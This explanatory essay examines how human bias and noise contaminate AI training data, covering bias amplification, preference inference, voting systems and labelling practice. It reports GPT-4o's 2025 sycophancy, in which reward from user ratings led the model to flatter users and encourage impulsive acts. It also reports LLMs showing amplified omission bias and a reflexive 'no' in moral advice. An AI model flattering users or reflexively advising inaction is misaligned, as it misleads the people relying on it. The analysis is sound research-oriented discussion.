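Their first answers also changed. Before they worked with the network, they called 49.9 percent of the sets sad, so after some practice they had no bias left. While working with it, they averaged 56.3 percent. The figure rose steadily as they saw more of its answers, from 50.7 percent in the first block of trials with the network to 61.4 percent in the last.

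The same chain without a network did not amplify the bias. People who studied other participants' answers and then judged new faces said "sad" 54.8 percent of the time, close to the original 53 percent. Showing their answers to another group did not make that group more biased. When Glickman and Sharot told participants that the network was another person, or that another person was an AI, the bias grew, but by less than when participants knowingly worked with the network. This suggests that bias grows both because the network's bias is stronger and steadier and because people learn more readily from something labelled as AI.

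The researchers describe a feedback loop in which small errors grow. Their experiment completed one round, from people to network and back to people, but did not train a second network on the newly biased answers. A second round would probably start from a larger bias than the first, but it is unclear how far the process would run, because people have other sources of information about whether faces are sad. Working with an accurate system improved people's judgments, so the danger lies in the bias rather than in learning from software.

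The result matters for any organisation that collects new training data from staff who already use its software. If the loan reviewer sees the model's recommendations before she decides, her decisions will partly reflect them. A bank that retrained the model on those decisions would be treating the model's earlier output as new human judgment.

### Language models and the preference for doing nothing

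Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful action. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared chatbots' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When the best overall result conflicted with a moral rule, people leaned towards inaction, and the models did so more strongly.

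A second study found that most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question, a bias that people didn't share. For example, a chatbot that says no when a woman asks whether she should tell a friend that his wife is having an affair would also tend to say no if she asked whether she should keep quiet. Cheung and colleagues found that GPT-4o was an exception. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the patterns held across different prompting methods and types of dilemma.

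To find the source of the biases, Cheung and her co-authors compared models with and without fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a system that continues text into a chatbot. They concluded that the biases probably came from fine-tuning. The text used in earlier training already contains plenty of human omission bias, so if the models were simply imitating it, they should have shown the amplified version before fine-tuning. The "no" bias also suggests that fine-tuning is the source, because people facing the same dilemmas don't have it, so the models can't have copied it from ordinary moral judgments.

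Fine-tuning has several parts, however, and the comparison doesn't separate them. Developers train chatbots on sample answers, on people's choices between pairs of replies, and often on written rules about avoiding harm. If the people comparing replies slightly prefer cautious advice, rewarding the preferred reply could make the chatbot give cautious advice almost every time, much as the bank's cut-off turned 60 percent into a yes. Or a developer may have deliberately taught the model to refuse when in doubt, which would be a design decision rather than contamination of the training data.

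The format of the test can also affect the answers. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, which put the same dilemmas to people, ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet, warns that a model may favour an option because of its position in the list or because it is labelled "A". Asking each question in both directions, as the second study did, guards against mistaking such a preference for a moral view.

Developers have since replaced the models of GPT-4o's generation, so these figures don't show how strong the bias is in current models. *CogBias* (2026) tries to measure and reduce biases including omission bias and status quo bias, which is a preference for leaving things as they are. The two are easy to confuse because doing nothing usually preserves the status quo. They differ when a patient will get worse unless a doctor acts, because inaction then brings change. *OMIT the Action* (2026) looks for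 omission bias that persists when a question is reframed, on matters where philosophers disagree.

That disagreement makes it hard to say how much of the bias a developer should remove. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* argues that people's mental shortcuts often serve them well, and that anyone correcting a model must first choose which ones it should keep. Many people believe on reflection that killing is worse than letting die, so for them some preference for inaction is a matter of principle. They could reasonably want a chatbot to share that preference about as strongly as they do. But no such principle can justify advising someone not to speak up and then, when she rewords the question, advising her not to keep quiet.

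## Inferring principles from flawed choices

A developer who copies the triage officer's decisions will build a system that leaves the woman with chest pain waiting at five in the morning. The developer could instead treat the decisions as evidence of what the officer was trying to do. If the records suggest that the officer wants to treat the most urgent patients first, a system built to do that could give her a bed.

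The main technique for inferring principles from choices is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and software learns by trial and error to get high scores. The inverse method looks for a reward function that would explain someone's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that developers often prefer this method to imitation when a system has to outperform people or work in unfamiliar surroundings. An officer's habits from a ward with twenty beds may be no use on a ward with five, but the aim of treating urgent patients first still applies.

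### The usual model of human error

To work back from choices to values, a developer has to assume something about how people turn values into choices. The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always:

P(action) proportional to exp(β × value)

β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as it grows, they get closer to always choosing the best option.

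Suppose an officer has one free bed and two patients. By her own values, giving the bed to the first patient is worth 3 and giving it to the second is worth 2. If β is 1, the chance that she picks the first patient is:

exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(2)) = 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4) = 0.73

If β is 2, the chance rises to 0.88. With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model from the kidney studies, with β setting the scale.

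Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from choices to values. If the officer picks the first patient in 73 of 100 such cases, then β times the gap in value is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1. The records fit both a gap of 1 with a β of 1 and a gap of 2 with a β of 0.5. This ambiguity usually does little harm, because the first patient has the higher value either way.

The model works well if the officer only slips occasionally, mostly on close calls, but it fails if she is biased. Suppose a man and a woman both deserve an urgency score of 70, but the officer underrates the woman by 8 points. With a β of 0.1 per point, she gives the man the bed 69 percent of the time. A system given β but not the bias will calculate ln(0.69 / 0.31) / 0.1 = 8 and infer that she values treating the man 8 points more than treating the woman. The estimate of her values then includes the whole bias, and more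 cases of the same kind would only increase the system's statistical confidence in that estimate.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model could predict each cigarette correctly and still be wrong about what this person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would guess that the student underestimated the work. A system that allows only for random error can't distinguish this student from one who overestimated the work and wanted to finish even later.

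Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and had software infer their values from their behaviour. When the software treated a biased person's mistakes as random, its conclusions could be worse than its initial guesses. In one example, a person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. The software concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to them.

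People who are still learning a task cause a similar problem, because their early choices are worse than their later ones. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, model an observer who watches such a person improve. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring the person's preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. Their learner gets better at achieving fixed aims, unlike a participant in a kidney study who comes to believe that waiting time matters.

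### Why behaviour fits many sets of values

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the difficulty goes deeper than the choice of error model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A person's behaviour depends on their values and on their way of turning values into actions, including any biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner.
2. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose the observer even knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so that there is nothing left to observe.
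3. For any set of values, there is a planner that would produce exactly this behaviour. The proof is short, because one possible planner ignores the values and always outputs the behaviour.
4. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any set of values.
5. Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Here, however, some of the simplest explanations are absurd.
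6. The explanation that people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than the absurd ones.
7. An observer therefore needs assumptions about values or planners that neither the behaviour nor a preference for simplicity can supply.

Suppose a triage officer ranks older patients last whenever beds run short. The table lists some of the explanations that fit.

| What the officer values | How she turns it into choices | What a system with those values would do |
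| --- | --- | --- |
| Saving the patients with the most life ahead of them | Accurately | Treat older patients last |
| Treating by urgency, whatever the patient's age | With an automatic penalty for age | Treat the most urgent patients first |
| Saving the patients with the least life ahead of them | By always doing the opposite of what she values | Treat older patients first |
| Nothing | By fixed habit | Have no reason to prefer any patient |
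| Doing exactly what she does | Accurately | Copy her |

All five predict the same decisions, so no record of her decisions can distinguish between them. Accepting the last would mean going back to imitating her decisions instead of looking for the values behind them.

The fifth premise measures simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Any explanation that fits produces the officer's behaviour when run, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The last two rows of the table need only this description and a line or two of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. The third row is the first with both parts reversed, and a program that picks the worst option is no longer than one that picks the best.

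Armstrong and Mindermann present the sixth premise as a conjecture. They argue that a reasonable explanation must include the exact size of every bias, and so must account for why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also specify what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about between cultures and sometimes from one day to the next. These are good reasons for the premise, but they don't prove it. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the reasonable explanation is a single character.

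The argument would hold without the sixth premise, though in a weaker form. Even if the reasonable explanation were among the shortest, its reversed version would be about as short, and a system that chose the reversed version would aim for the opposite of what the person wants. The system can't avoid this risk by acting cautiously, either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues which implies that, whatever the system does, its shortfall under some possible set of values is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

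### Bias or conviction

It is implausible that the officer does the opposite of what she values. Choosing between the first two rows of the table is harder, because real officers could fit either. One officer may believe that a 30-year-old has more to lose than an 80-year-old, and another may believe that age is irrelevant but automatically take older patients' complaints less seriously.

A hospital could give the officer more time for each patient and see whether the penalty for age disappears. If it does, most people would call the penalty a bias. That conclusion assumes that slow choices are closer to a person's values than fast ones, as Agan and her co-authors did when they called the considered choice the "preference". The assumption is sensible, but the experiment doesn't test it. An officer with a firm conviction about age might also drop the penalty when she has time to think about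 who will read the file.

Asking her usually helps, but her answer is also behaviour, and an observer needs some reason to think that she is sincere and knows what she values. She might defend the ranking as a principle only because she has followed it for years. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's judgments about their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

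Knowing how someone reached a decision can help identify what they wanted. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand and calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and calculate from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that his hand is even better. Her action is the same in both cases, though her aims are opposite. Someone who could see whether she had relied on the cards or on Bob's manner could tell which aim she had. With a real person, this would mean reading the relevant process in the brain and knowing what it represents.

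People work out each other's motives every day and often agree, which is a natural objection to the argument. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this fact but reply that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. This seems right, and it makes the argument less pessimistic than it first appears, because developers can build such assumptions into a system too, though they can't expect a larger data set to provide them.

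### Building in a known bias

One option is to describe a bias mathematically and include it in the model of how people choose. Evans and colleagues did this for temptation, using a formula in which people divide the value of a reward by 1 + k × delay. If k is 1 and the delay is in days, $100 today is worth 100, while $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. Thirty days earlier, the same two rewards are worth 100/31 = 3.2 and 110/32 = 3.4, so the person plans to wait for the $110 but takes the $100 when the day comes.

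In one simulation by Evans and colleagues, a person walking towards a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and goes into the shop instead. A person who foresees the temptation takes a longer route to avoid it. The researchers then gave their software three outings by one simulated person, who ended up at the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The results from a model that did not account for temptation indicated that the person preferred doughnuts. The model that did account for it assigned a 59 percent probability to the person preferring the café.

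That is only slightly better than even, which seems appropriate for three outings. It also depends on treating the undiscounted value as what the person really prefers. Evans and colleagues compared the model's reasoning with people's by asking 120 participants to explain a walker's route. The participants rated explanations involving temptation highest, but they had already seen the walker choose the café on two earlier outings. The walkers were also invented, so the experiment could show that the model's assumptions match people's, but not that those assumptions are true.

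The method needs a correct list of biases. If the officer who ranks older patients last does so because she believes it is right, a model that includes an age bias could misclassify her belief as a bias.

### Learning the bias from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid such a list by having a neural network learn how a person plans. They simulated people moving around small grids in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation, and each kind was simulated with and without random noise. The network had to infer which squares each person valued.

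Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the team had to add assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also either gave the network the person's values for some tasks, or started it as a nearly perfect planner and let it adjust from there. The table averages their published results over six kinds of person without noise and six with it. Each figure is the reward available from acting on the inferred values, as a percentage of the maximum.

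| Method | People without random noise | People with random noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network that assumes random error only | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns the planner, with some values known | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns the planner, starting from near-perfect planning | 87% | 86% |
| The same network without that starting point | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes near-perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

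In the fourth row, the network had to learn both the values and the planner, with almost no information to distinguish the two. It predicted people's moves more accurately than the other methods did but learned the least about what people wanted. A developer who tested only the methods' predictions would therefore have chosen it.

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helped, but that the benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact calculation with an approximate network. The first and last columns of their results support this for people without noise, but with noise, the exact calculation did far worse than the learned planners. A fairer conclusion is that an exact model is better when its assumptions roughly hold and can be much worse when they don't.

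The tests also made it easy to infer goals from biased choices. As Shah and colleagues point out, a person who takes a poor route but reaches the best square still reveals which square is best. A triage officer's bias, however, affects who gets the bed, so there may be no correct outcome to observe.

### When a bias helps

Chan and colleagues found that a bias can even make someone's values easier to infer, provided that the software models the bias correctly. If a person always picks the better option, their choices look the same whether that option is slightly better or much better. A person who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the gap is small, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer the better option.

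The same effect appeared in a simulated car. A driver who planned well merged between two other cars whether or not they cared much about speed, but a short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed went off the road to overtake. The software had to infer which of four possible sets of values a driver had, so guessing would give the right set a probability of 25 percent. The software gave it about 25 percent when the driver was the one who looked furthest ahead, and typically about 50 percent when the driver was the most short-sighted.

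In most of these tests, the researchers gave the software the bias in advance. Modeling the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength, was often enough to beat the assumption of random error, but a person still had to specify the kind. Chan and colleagues used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true values well enough to check the software's inferences against them. They also suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that their values show more clearly, which might be reasonable in a simulator but not with real patients.

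A system that classifies someone's choices as biased also has a reason to overrule that person. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a robot that best served an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If hospital software mistakes an officer's principle for a bias, it will override a principle it was meant to help her follow.

### Two selves at the same screen

Developers of consumer software face this problem constantly, because they mostly see what users do in the moment. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares these developers to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The host refills it, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

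Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and treats the second self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user looks at a series of posts or videos. After each item, there is a probability q that the forward-looking self still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item appeals to the impulsive self, in which case the user goes on to the next one whatever the forward-looking self wants. While interested, the forward-looking self gets an average value of v from each item. Each item also costs W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead. This gives:

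average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

The second term in each formula covers the time after the forward-looking self wants to stop. This extra time makes the session longer and the user worse off. If the net value would be negative, the forward-looking self stays away from the platform.

Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9.

| Pull on the impulsive self (p) | Average session, in items | Net value to the user |
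| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0, because the user has quit |

A platform that measures only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left, even though the user gets nothing from the platform when sessions are longest. The platform could also have reached 14 items by making the content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.93 and p at zero. The net value would then be 7 instead of 1, but the platform couldn't distinguish the two changes by session length alone.

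This happens in the model even though the platform only wants to make its users happy. If more tempting items are also more valuable, session length and net value can rise together for a while before they diverge, so Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that all tempting content is bad. Their work is theoretical and doesn't measure any real platform. It also assumes that the forward-looking self is the one to side with, which behaviour alone can't establish. Some people plan too cautiously and are later glad that they gave in to an impulse.

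### The flattering chatbot

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training scored the model's replies using several reward signals and made high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI believes that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies, and that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

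A change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 2 points above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering reply 3 points ahead. If the ratings get 30 percent of the weight, the candid reply comes out ahead by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. At 50 percent, the flattering reply comes out ahead by 0.5, so training now pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

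OpenAI's checks before release relied on some of the same evidence. Its standard tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI's account is good evidence about its process but weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. The company called the account an early assessment, gave no figures for the effect of the ratings, and had changed several things at once. It said the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the flattery worse in some cases.

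In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users enjoy a reply and later regret it, as with the crisps, but it may not help when the flattery convinces them. Someone who believes a chatbot's praise for a bad business plan could give the reply a thumbs-up today and rate it just as highly next month. People thinking about the long term can still choose badly if they have been misled, so a developer also needs to check whether the praise was true.

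### Three consistent officers

Even if a developer removed every bias and passing mood from the records, people with sound principles could still disagree, and combining their views could produce a position that none of them holds.

Three triage officers have to rank three patients for one bed. The first ranks by urgency, the second by the years of life treatment would save, and the third by time spent waiting.

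| | Urgency score | Years of life saved | Hours waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient A | 80 | 10 | 4 |
| Patient B | 70 | 30 | 3 |
| Patient C | 60 | 20 | 5 |

Suppose three officers rank three options. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two officers prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, although each officer is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

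Whoever sets the order of the votes decides which patient gets treated. If the hospital first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C gets the bed. If it starts with B and C, A gets it.

A standard preference model hides the problem because it gives each patient a single score, and such scores can't represent preferences that form a cycle. If a developer pools the officers' comparisons and fits a Bradley-Terry model, each patient has won three comparisons and lost three, so all get the same score, even though none of the officers considers them tied.

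### Letting models of people vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, propose a way to automate such decisions when there are no agreed principles to program. It has four steps:

1. Ask many people to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Use each person's answers to build a model of their preferences over all possible outcomes.
3. Combine the individual models into one that approximates the preferences of the whole group.
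4. When a dilemma arises, use the combined model to work out how people would rank the available options, and apply a voting rule to choose one.

The team built a version for self-driving cars using about 18.3 million comparisons that 1.3 million people made on the Moral Machine. Each person made 14 comparisons on average, fewer than the few dozen the team suggests collecting. They intend the vote for cases where the car cannot technically avoid the dilemma and the law doesn't settle it.

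In the version Noothigattu and colleagues built, each outcome has an average score that depends on features such as the number and age of the victims. Individual scores vary randomly around that average, with the same spread for every outcome. They prove that under this model, the outcome with the highest average score wins under many common voting rules, including plurality voting, which counts first choices, and the Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking.

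The result is convenient, because different voting rules can otherwise choose different winners. But the rules agree because the third step gives each outcome a single average score, which prevents a cycle like the three officers'. The proof shows that the choice of voting rule doesn't matter for the combined model, though the choice can still matter for the people the model represents.

The combined model can also be wrong about individuals, because the team's version adds up weighted features and some people don't decide that way. An officer might treat anyone with an urgency score above 90 first and otherwise go by waiting time. When Keswani and colleagues simulated people who followed branching rules like this, a model that only added up features still made many errors, even with the best available weights. Asking better questions couldn't fix this, because no set of weights could reproduce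 the rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues identify another problem with a related kidney-exchange proposal, which derived weights for types of patient from 289 people's choices. People might choose a young patient over an old one 90 percent of the time even if nearly all of them favour the young patient by only a small margin. The 90 percent measures how often they choose the young patient, not whether they think saving that patient is worth nine times as much. A hospital that used it as a measure of value could sacrifice several old patients for one young one, though nobody had endorsed doing so.

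Conitzer and co-authors, quoted by Noothigattu and colleagues, argue for voting on the grounds that combining many people's views cancels out individual moral mistakes. But if most voters shared a prejudice, the outcome would reflect it.

### When everyone agrees

Choices may be wrong even when they are stable and unanimous. If every selector at St George's had sincerely endorsed the penalty for foreign names, the penalty would still have been wrong.

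A German ethics commission's 2017 guidelines prohibit a self-driving car from distinguishing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition when an accident is unavoidable. They leave room for programming that reduces the overall number of injuries. The prohibition doesn't depend on what the public prefers, so the Moral Machine's finding that users favour the young gives no reason to change it. A voting system could comply by leaving these features out of the options people vote on.

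The argument for such a rule is that a majority shouldn't decide whose life counts for less. Older people could lose every vote about age, however strongly they objected. But experts can share prejudices too, and a commission has to justify its authority to the drivers and pedestrians whose lives depend on its rules. People's moral reactions may also reflect a good reason that a short list of principles has missed.

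The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Guy Kahane and Christopher Gyngell argue that public preferences should have some weight in policy, but only after ethical scrutiny, so that a view doesn't become a rule just because it is popular in a survey.

Which preferences a policy keeps depends largely on how they are scrutinized. A policy that kept only the preferences Moral Machine users later confirmed on the sliders would drop social status and might keep age, while the German rule excludes age regardless.

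Supporters of favoring the young can argue that an 80-year-old has already had the years a child would lose, and that everyone who lives long enough benefits from the rule when young and is disadvantaged by it when old. Opponents can reply that the 80-year-old, like the child, has only one life to lose.

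## Collecting decisions that are fit to learn from

A hospital that wants to train software on its triage officers' decisions can prevent some contamination while collecting the data, though no single method prevents all of it. The hospital can have officers score some patients twice, control who scores which patient and when, hide facts that shouldn't count, or record what happened to patients instead of what officers decided.

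| Remedy | What it can reduce | What it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking the same person again on other days | Passing states and chance | Stable bias |
| Assigning cases to times and raters at random | Accidental links between a group and a rater's mood or strictness | Scatter, and any bias the raters share |
| Hiding a group attribute from raters | Bias that the attribute triggers | Bias that stand-ins for it trigger |
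| Allowing more time | Errors of haste, and perhaps some group bias | Bias that survives reflection |
| Using varied raters | Biases that differ between raters | Biases they have in common |
| Training on outcomes | The direct effect of the rater's bias and mood | Missing outcomes, and flaws in how people measure them |
| Asking for reasons | Confusion about what a choice meant | Reasons that people invent afterwards |
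| Noise-robust training | Random mistakes in labels | Mistakes that depend on the group |

### Three answers instead of one

On the hard kidney pairs, people gave their usual answer about 86 percent of the time. If someone answers three times and the answers are independent, the majority matches the usual answer when all three do or when exactly two do:

0.86³ + 3 × 0.86² × 0.14 = 0.636 + 0.311 = 0.947

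Collecting three answers instead of one triples the work and reduces the share of mismatches from 14 percent to about 5 percent. Five answers would reduce it to 2.2 percent.

The real gain is probably smaller, because 86 percent is an average over people who differ. Boerstler and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 14 points. Suppose half the participants always gave their usual answer and the other half gave it 72 percent of the time. The average and the spread would be about the same as in the study, but the majority of three answers would match the usual answer only 90.4 percent of the time. Asking again can't improve the answers of people who always give the same one, so the average gain is about half as large.

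The calculation also fails if all three answers come from the same bad day. Suppose an officer gives her usual answer 92 percent of the time on nine days out of ten, but only 32 percent of the time on the tenth, when she has hardly slept. Overall, she still gives it 86 percent of the time. A majority vote of three answers from separate days produces the usual answer 94.7 percent of the time, as before. If the three answers come from the same day, the vote produces it 90.8 percent of the time on average, but only 24 percent of the time on the bad day. That is lower than the 32 percent for a single answer because a majority vote favors the answer that is already more likely that day.

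A developer can check whether the day affects people's answers by repeating cases both within a session and across sessions, as the larger kidney studies did. In the invented example, two answers to the same case differ 18 percent of the time when given on the same day and 24 percent when given on different days. Equal rates would suggest that people waver from moment to moment rather than from day to day. But people who recognise a case may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, which also makes same-day answers agree more often. Shuffling the facts and leaving a gap between repeats reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

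Keeping all three answers is better than keeping only the majority answer, because a two-to-one split may mean that the officer finds the patients nearly equal.

Repeat scoring also reduces the number of patients a hospital can score on a fixed budget. Instead of scoring 1,000 patients three times, it could score 3,000 patients once. Training already averages out random errors across similar patients, so a model will often learn more from the larger set. Repeats are most useful in the test set, where noisy answers make a good model look worse than it is, and in a sample large enough to measure how noisy the officers' scores are.

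### Checks on each rater

Repeated cases show how consistent a rater is, and attention checks show whether the rater is reading the cases. In each session of the second kidney study, Boerstler and colleagues included two attention checks, which were pairs in which one patient would lose years of life from the transplant. They discarded all of a participant's answers from any session in which the participant failed a check. In the larger study by Keswani and colleagues, 183 of 1,410 participants, or 13 percent, failed at least one attention check.

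Boerstler and colleagues also made participants confirm each choice, but that does little against changes in people's answers from one day to the next, because participants will confirm an answer they mean at the time.

Inconsistent raters aren't always careless. Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers were less stable when the choice was closer for them and when their choices depended on more facts. A strict cut-off for consistency would therefore favour people who look at one fact and ignore the rest. It would be fairer to compare raters on the same cases and talk to those who do poorly.

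### Shuffling the files

In the loan example, a reviewer's moods widened the gap between two groups from 10 points to 18, because one group's files mostly reached her on good days. If the bank shuffled the files before handing them out, the gap would return to about 10. Her moods would still make her decisions vary at random, but the effect would no longer look like a judgment about a group.

If the bank can't shuffle, it can at least record when she read each file and in what order. It could then compare the groups within each kind of day and find the 10-point gap on both. This works only if both groups appear on both kinds of day and the bank can tell the days apart. Shuffling also covers influences that nobody thought to record, like drilling next door.

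Hearing cases in random order would have settled much of the dispute about Israeli parole rulings, where lawyers and prison schedules affected whose case came last. In the simulator study by Wang and colleagues, random order would have separated the effect of extra seconds from the effect of practice.

Random assignment to raters matters for the same reason. If a strict reviewer handles most applications from one neighbourhood, a model trained on those decisions will treat applicants from there as bad risks. A hospital can't make a patient with chest pain wait for a randomly chosen officer, but it can take past files, remove the original scores and give them to officers in random order. The new scores won't reflect anything the first officer saw at the bedside but didn't record.

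### Hiding what shouldn't count

A school can hide applicants' names from its selectors, or let the selectors see the names and delete that column before training. Only hiding the names from selectors keeps them from affecting the decisions. If selectors penalized applicants for their names, the labels already reflect that penalty, and a model can recover much of it from birthplace or postcode.

Hiding a name before the decision can also go wrong. In a French experiment that Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon published in 2015, the public employment service randomly sent employers either ordinary or anonymous résumés. Employers who received anonymous ones were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates. The researchers suggested that the participating firms, which had volunteered, may have been unusually well disposed towards minorities. They also suggested that employers who could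 see a candidate's background might have made allowances for a weak point, such as a gap in employment.

The result shows that the effect of hiding information depends on how raters were using it. Hiding names could still work at a school like St George's, where selectors penalised applicants for their names. Hiding a patient's sex from a triage officer would remove the officer's eight-point penalty, but also any proper use the officer makes of sex in judging the risk of illness.

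A hospital could measure the effect first. Officers could score a few hundred old chest-pain files, with the patient's sex switched in a random selection of them. The average difference in scores would show how much the stated sex changes the score. Doctors would still have to decide how much of that difference is medically justified. The hospital should also keep each patient's real sex in a separate, protected file, since nobody can check a model for bias against women without knowing which patients are women.

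Developers also choose which facts the model receives. If the label contains a penalty for living in a certain postcode, giving the model the postcode helps it predict the label by reproducing that penalty. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* describes a widely shared view that developers should supply all the data they have, because a model will ignore whatever doesn't help. That reasoning assumes that the label is sound.

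### More time and a wider mix of raters

Giving people more time is a sensible precaution, but the film experiments by Agan and her co-authors provide only weak evidence that it reduces group bias. The case for more time is stronger in moral dilemmas about cars, where haste changed answers by up to 11 points.

Keswani and colleagues found that slower answers were less stable, even after accounting for how close the choice was. A developer should give raters enough time but shouldn't grade them on speed.

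Varied raters help when their biases point in different directions. Suppose raters come from two groups, and each rater favours their own group by 3 points. If 80 percent of raters belong to group A, the pooled answers favour A by 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.8 points. With equal numbers, the favouritism cancels. But women can also underrate chest pain in women, and then hiring more women as raters won't remove that bias. Similarly, Frank and colleagues found that supposedly neutral onlookers answered much as car passengers did. A survey with more people who usually walk might have produced different answers.

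Variety also brings in people with different principles, and averaging their answers may produce a policy that none of them accepts. The developer should record who gave each answer in order to examine the groups separately before pooling them.

### Choosing annotators by mood

If mood and fatigue spoil labels, a developer could try to send each case to an annotator (a person who labels data) who is cheerful and rested. Mortágua (2025) tested this idea with simulated annotators in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, a master's dissertation at the University of Coimbra. In active learning, software picks the examples whose labels would improve it most. Mortágua added a recommender that picks the annotator for each example based on past accuracy, current mood and fatigue.

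She created three teams of 30 annotators, who labelled five data sets, including handwritten digits, items of clothing and wine quality. She assumed that each point of mood above a person's own average, on a scale of 1 to 10, raised accuracy by 6 percent, and that each point below lowered it by the same amount. Fatigue began after 50 labels and rose one level with every 20 labels after that. She found no measurements of how fatigue affects labelling, so she tried an accuracy loss of 2 percent per level and then 4 percent.

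| Gain over choosing by past accuracy alone | Fatigue costs 2% per level | Fatigue costs 4% per level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct labels | 37% | 42% |
| Accuracy of the trained model | 2.5% | 3.7% |

The gain in labels follows largely from the assumptions. The simulation made mood and fatigue affect accuracy, and the recommender had data on both, so it was bound to choose better. Mortágua calls the result expected. The 6 percent comes from research linking happiness to productivity in other kinds of work. She lowered the published figures because productivity includes speed, but she found no study that measured how mood affects the accuracy of labels.

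The comparison also makes the proposal look better than it is. A selector that considers only past accuracy tends to keep choosing the same few people, who then become exhausted in the simulation. Someone who did all 204 labels in one of the simulation's work periods would reach the eighth level of fatigue and lose 16 or 32 percent. But the ten most accurate annotators could have shared the 408 labels from two periods, with each doing fewer than 50. Mortágua didn't test such a rota, which would need no information about anyone's mood.

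The trained models improved much less than the labels did. One would expect this if training already averages out many random mistakes. On the breast cancer data, where the model was over 95 percent accurate from the start, better labels made no real difference.

Choosing cheerful annotators could do harm when the task is moral judgment. The correct label for a digit doesn't depend on the annotator's mood, but in experiments by Gawronski and colleagues, people in a happy mood responded less to moral norms. If a developer always chose cheerful people, their mood would bias the data consistently, and averaging would no longer remove the bias.

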